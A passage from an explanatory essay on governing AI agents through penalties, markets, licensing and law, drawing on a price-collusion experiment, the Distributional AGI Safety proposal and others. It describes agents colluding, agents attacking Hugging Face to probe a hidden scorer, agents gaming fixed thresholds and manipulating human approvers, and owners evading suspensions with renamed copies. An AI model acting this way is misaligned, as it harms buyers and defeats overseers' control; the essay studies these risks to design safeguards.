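| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced the average score for all six combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

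The threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself. The institution warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. If the firms had worked out in advance that collusion would be unprofitable, there would have been few fines. They seem to have learned partly by being punished, which is acceptable when a mistake affects prices but not when it is irreversible.

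The scores are also only an indirect measure of whether buyers were better off. They measure how far each firm specialises and how much of each product comes from one firm, the same two things the Oracle monitors. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Lin's firms often settled near the 80-and-5 split in the last column of the first table. The price at that split is lower than under competition, but it would still be scored as severe collusion because each firm specialises so heavily. The graph clearly changed the firms' behaviour, but prices would be a better measure of whether it protected buyers.

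It is also unclear whether the fines alone explain the improvement under the graph. Governed agents received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while agents with the written ban received the same text throughout. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback. Testing a group that received the notices without the fines would help separate the two effects.

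Penalties may also need to outlast the incentive to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) had pairs of agents play a repeated game until they colluded, then removed the incentive, replaced agents or deleted parts of their memory. If collusion has become a habit, a penalty just large enough to cancel the current gain may not end it.

### Markets built for AI agents

The governance graph responds to a broader proposal from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents rather than in a single system. For example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, another analyse them and a fourth assemble a financial report that none could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately could miss abilities that emerge only when they work together.

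They propose confining such agents to a controlled market with four layers of protection:

1. Market rules, such as deposits that an agent loses if it misbehaves and automatic halts when activity becomes dangerous.
2. Minimum standards for each agent, including alignment and a reliable way to switch it off.
3. Monitoring by people and software.
4. Outside institutions, such as liability law, insurance and international agreements.

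One market rule would charge agents for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Under this rule, it would pay a high fee for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for a new and useful one. The twenty factories could pay a similar fee for each litre of waste.

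The second layer means that distributional safety doesn't replace alignment. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents "must all be individually aligned", even though the market adds other protections. They also admit that the market would be hardest to control when it was most useful. Isolating an agent from the world limits both the damage and the work it can do, and every connection gives it a possible way out. People could approve each important action, but capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate them.

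Tomašev and colleagues also disagree with the governance graph's designers about whether agents should know the rules. The graph's manifest is public, so every agent can see what will happen if it breaks a rule, but also how much it can do without being penalised. In the two-firm experiment, one condition for lifting penalties was a concentration score of 0.65 or less, which a firm can meet while making 77 per cent of a product. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, so they want the triggers for intervention to be secret and to change, as in a financial audit.

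Secrecy is also risky because it can give agents a reason to attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how a hidden scorer would judge them. A compromise would be to publish the rules and penalties but keep the timing of inspections secret, much as drivers know the speed limit but not where the police will be.

### Copies and new names

Penalties work on people partly because people can't easily change their identity. A company can replace a suspended AI agent with an identical copy under a new name. If the replacement costs $c$, the company loses at most the smaller of the penalty $F$ and $c$. For example, if a factory can register a new controller for $5, a suspension that would have cost it $1,000 costs only $5, and breaking the waste limit is then profitable even if the meter detects every violation.

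An owner can also use copies to win votes. Suppose the twenty controllers vote on the river's rules and one owner registers 30 more, giving that owner 31 of 50 votes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a set of rules for agents that maintain shared knowledge, limits the influence of newcomers for this reason. If each newcomer's vote counts as a tenth of a full vote, the owner has only 4 of 23. The owner can still get around this limit by waiting until the newcomers become established members.

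| What human institutions rely on | Why it may fail for AI agents | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | An agent can come back under a new name | Tomašev and colleagues tie each agent's identity to a legal owner |
| Suspension | A copy can take over | Tomašev and colleagues require a deposit that the agent can lose |
| Learning from punishment | Some agents have no memory of it | *Deliberative Curation* lets agents and operators look up their standing |
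| Independent reviewers | Copies make the same mistakes | Törnberg picks reviewers from different operators and, if possible, different model families |
| Conscience and embarrassment | Agents may have neither | Pierucci and colleagues rely only on formal penalties |

Törnberg concludes that the people or organisations that operate agents must be accountable for them, and that records must show what each agent did and which model it used. This would stop a factory owner from escaping a fine by renaming her controller. She could still set up a new company to own it, so the rules for agents depend on ordinary company law.

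One advantage of copying agents is that researchers can give identical copies different rules and compare the results, which nobody can do with a town and its laws.

### Rules that agents make and rules that people make

AI agents could also govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents share a fishery that collapses if they take too much. They decide how much to catch, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were abundant, self-government increased the survival of intact communities by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when fish were so scarce that some agents could not survive, which is discouraging for the hope that self-government will hold in a crisis.

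Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes an earlier study, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, of games in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish those who don't. Traditional language models kept contributions at 69 to 94 per cent. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, contributed only 27 to 63 per cent, and their explicit reasoning led them to let others pay. These models are old and the figures may not apply to current ones, but the results are evidence against assuming that more capable agents will enforce rules on each other.

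Törnberg wants people to decide what agents work towards, and offers seven principles for the institutions around them. He illustrates these with a scientific journal for AI researchers:

| Principle | In the journal |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' work |
| Authority must answer for its decisions | Authors can appeal to an independent body |
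| Separate jobs that can conflict | One decision covers whether a paper is sound and another how much attention it deserves |
| Keep judgements independent | Reviewers write their assessments before seeing each other's |
| Reward criticism | Repeating an old experiment earns credit, and papers stay open to correction |
| People set the direction | People choose the research goals and agents choose the methods |
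| Revise the rules | Researchers compare different rules and change those that fail |

Törnberg expects each principle to create new problems. For example, an operator who must review papers may write worthless reviews, so someone has to check them. He treats the principles as hypotheses and proposes experiments to test them. He also runs MoltJournal, a journal that uses five of the principles, but he reports no results from it. The fishery study suggests that such experiments should include a severe shortage, because rules that work in good times may fail during one.

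### Treating AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for relying on institutions built for people and companies. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took a long time to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Similarly, before a hospital can use a new AI model for diagnosis, it has to test the model, train staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Such delays would give institutions time to adapt.

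Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter has a better chance of catching fraud because it can use data on where the message came from and how many people received it. They therefore favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which model will cause the harm, so it could reduce both $S$, the risk from single systems, and $T$, the remaining risk.

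Liability and insurance could give companies a reason to be careful. Suppose an AI system has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 million of damage in a year. An insurer would charge at least $10,000 to cover that risk. If a $4,000 safeguard halved the risk, the company would save $5,000 on insurance, so it should buy the safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues add that insurers could refuse to cover agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of the market.

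Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $1 million. It would have little reason to spend more than that on prevention. And if many companies cause the harm together, as with the fish, a court may not be able to tell who should pay.

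Licensing could prevent harm instead of compensating for it. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes that regulators score each system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, human control and record-keeping. A licence would cover one use in one place, and a low score on any of the five would be enough to refuse it. For dangerous uses, the low end of each score's margin of error would have to meet the threshold. If the threshold were 70, a system that scored 75 for alignment, plus or minus 10, would fail.

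The proposal is a blueprint by one author, and parts of it need work. It defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm but requires that score to exceed a minimum. Read literally, this rule would favour dangerous systems. The proposal's digital signatures could show that nobody had altered the evidence after approval, but not that the evidence was correct.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI also changes the institutions they rely on. Some courts already receive large numbers of AI-written claims, and Törnberg describes similar pressure on scientific journals. Adoption could also speed up. Tomašev and colleagues agree that it has often been slow, but warn that common standards for connecting agents could make it very fast, possibly too fast for the safeguards they propose. A company that already uses agents might switch to a better model in an afternoon, though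 a hospital would still need months to test a new diagnostic system.

### Laws and promises up to October 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the examples here. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to change it or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two months is too short to tell how well this works. The duties on the most capable models, such as testing them and reporting serious incidents, are aimed more at $S$ than at $T$, so a developer could meet them all and still sell software that helps every factory on the river compete harder.

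In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, which makes it a norm without an "or else" in Pierucci and colleagues' terms. It could still help if customers or investors punish companies that ignore their auditors.

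A company's promise can give way to competition. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two bottle factories faced the same choice when each could earn more by rushing, and a penalty that applied to both changed their decision. Anthropic's retreat is evidence against relying on one company's promise, but it doesn't show that a law binding all companies would fail.

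### Where institutions still need alignment research

Alignment researchers can object that a regulator needs to know what a system will do before deciding whether to allow it. This is a serious problem for licensing, because Saparning's scheme needs an alignment score that nobody can reliably produce. Even ability, which should be easier to measure, is hard to determine, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois's law will also need tests.

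The objection has less force when a rule applies to results. The Oracle in the two-firm experiment needed only the amount each firm produced, and a meter in a factory's pipe works the same way whatever the controller is trying to do. But someone has to know which results to measure, and has to measure them early enough to prevent harm that a fine can't undo, such as the death of fish.

Another objection is that institutions using AI will inherit its faults. Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI judges decide whether an agent has completed a complex task, because an ordinary program can't judge the quality of a report. They acknowledge that someone could manipulate the judges, and want independent bodies to provide and test them. METR faced the same difficulty when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack that Sol had taken part in. The two-firm experiment avoided the problem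 by using fixed calculations instead of an AI judge, which is possible only when violations are easy to count.

Institutions could also be captured by the people or systems they are meant to govern. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever controls the market's central registry and monitoring could switch off the protections or turn them against others. Several independent inspectors would make this harder, as long as they didn't all rely on the same AI model.

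Finally, rules may change more slowly than AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them later, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until more than five years after the proposal. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. Six months later, METR's standard method gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, though METR didn't consider the figure robust.

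Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better models matter only once people use them, and that adoption takes longer. That delay helps with hospitals and courts, but the Hugging Face attack took place during a test inside a company, before any customer was involved. Automatic penalties are much faster than laws, and in the two-firm experiment the first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had chosen the penalties after trial runs in the same market. If the agents had found a new way to collude, someone would have had to notice it and rewrite the rules.
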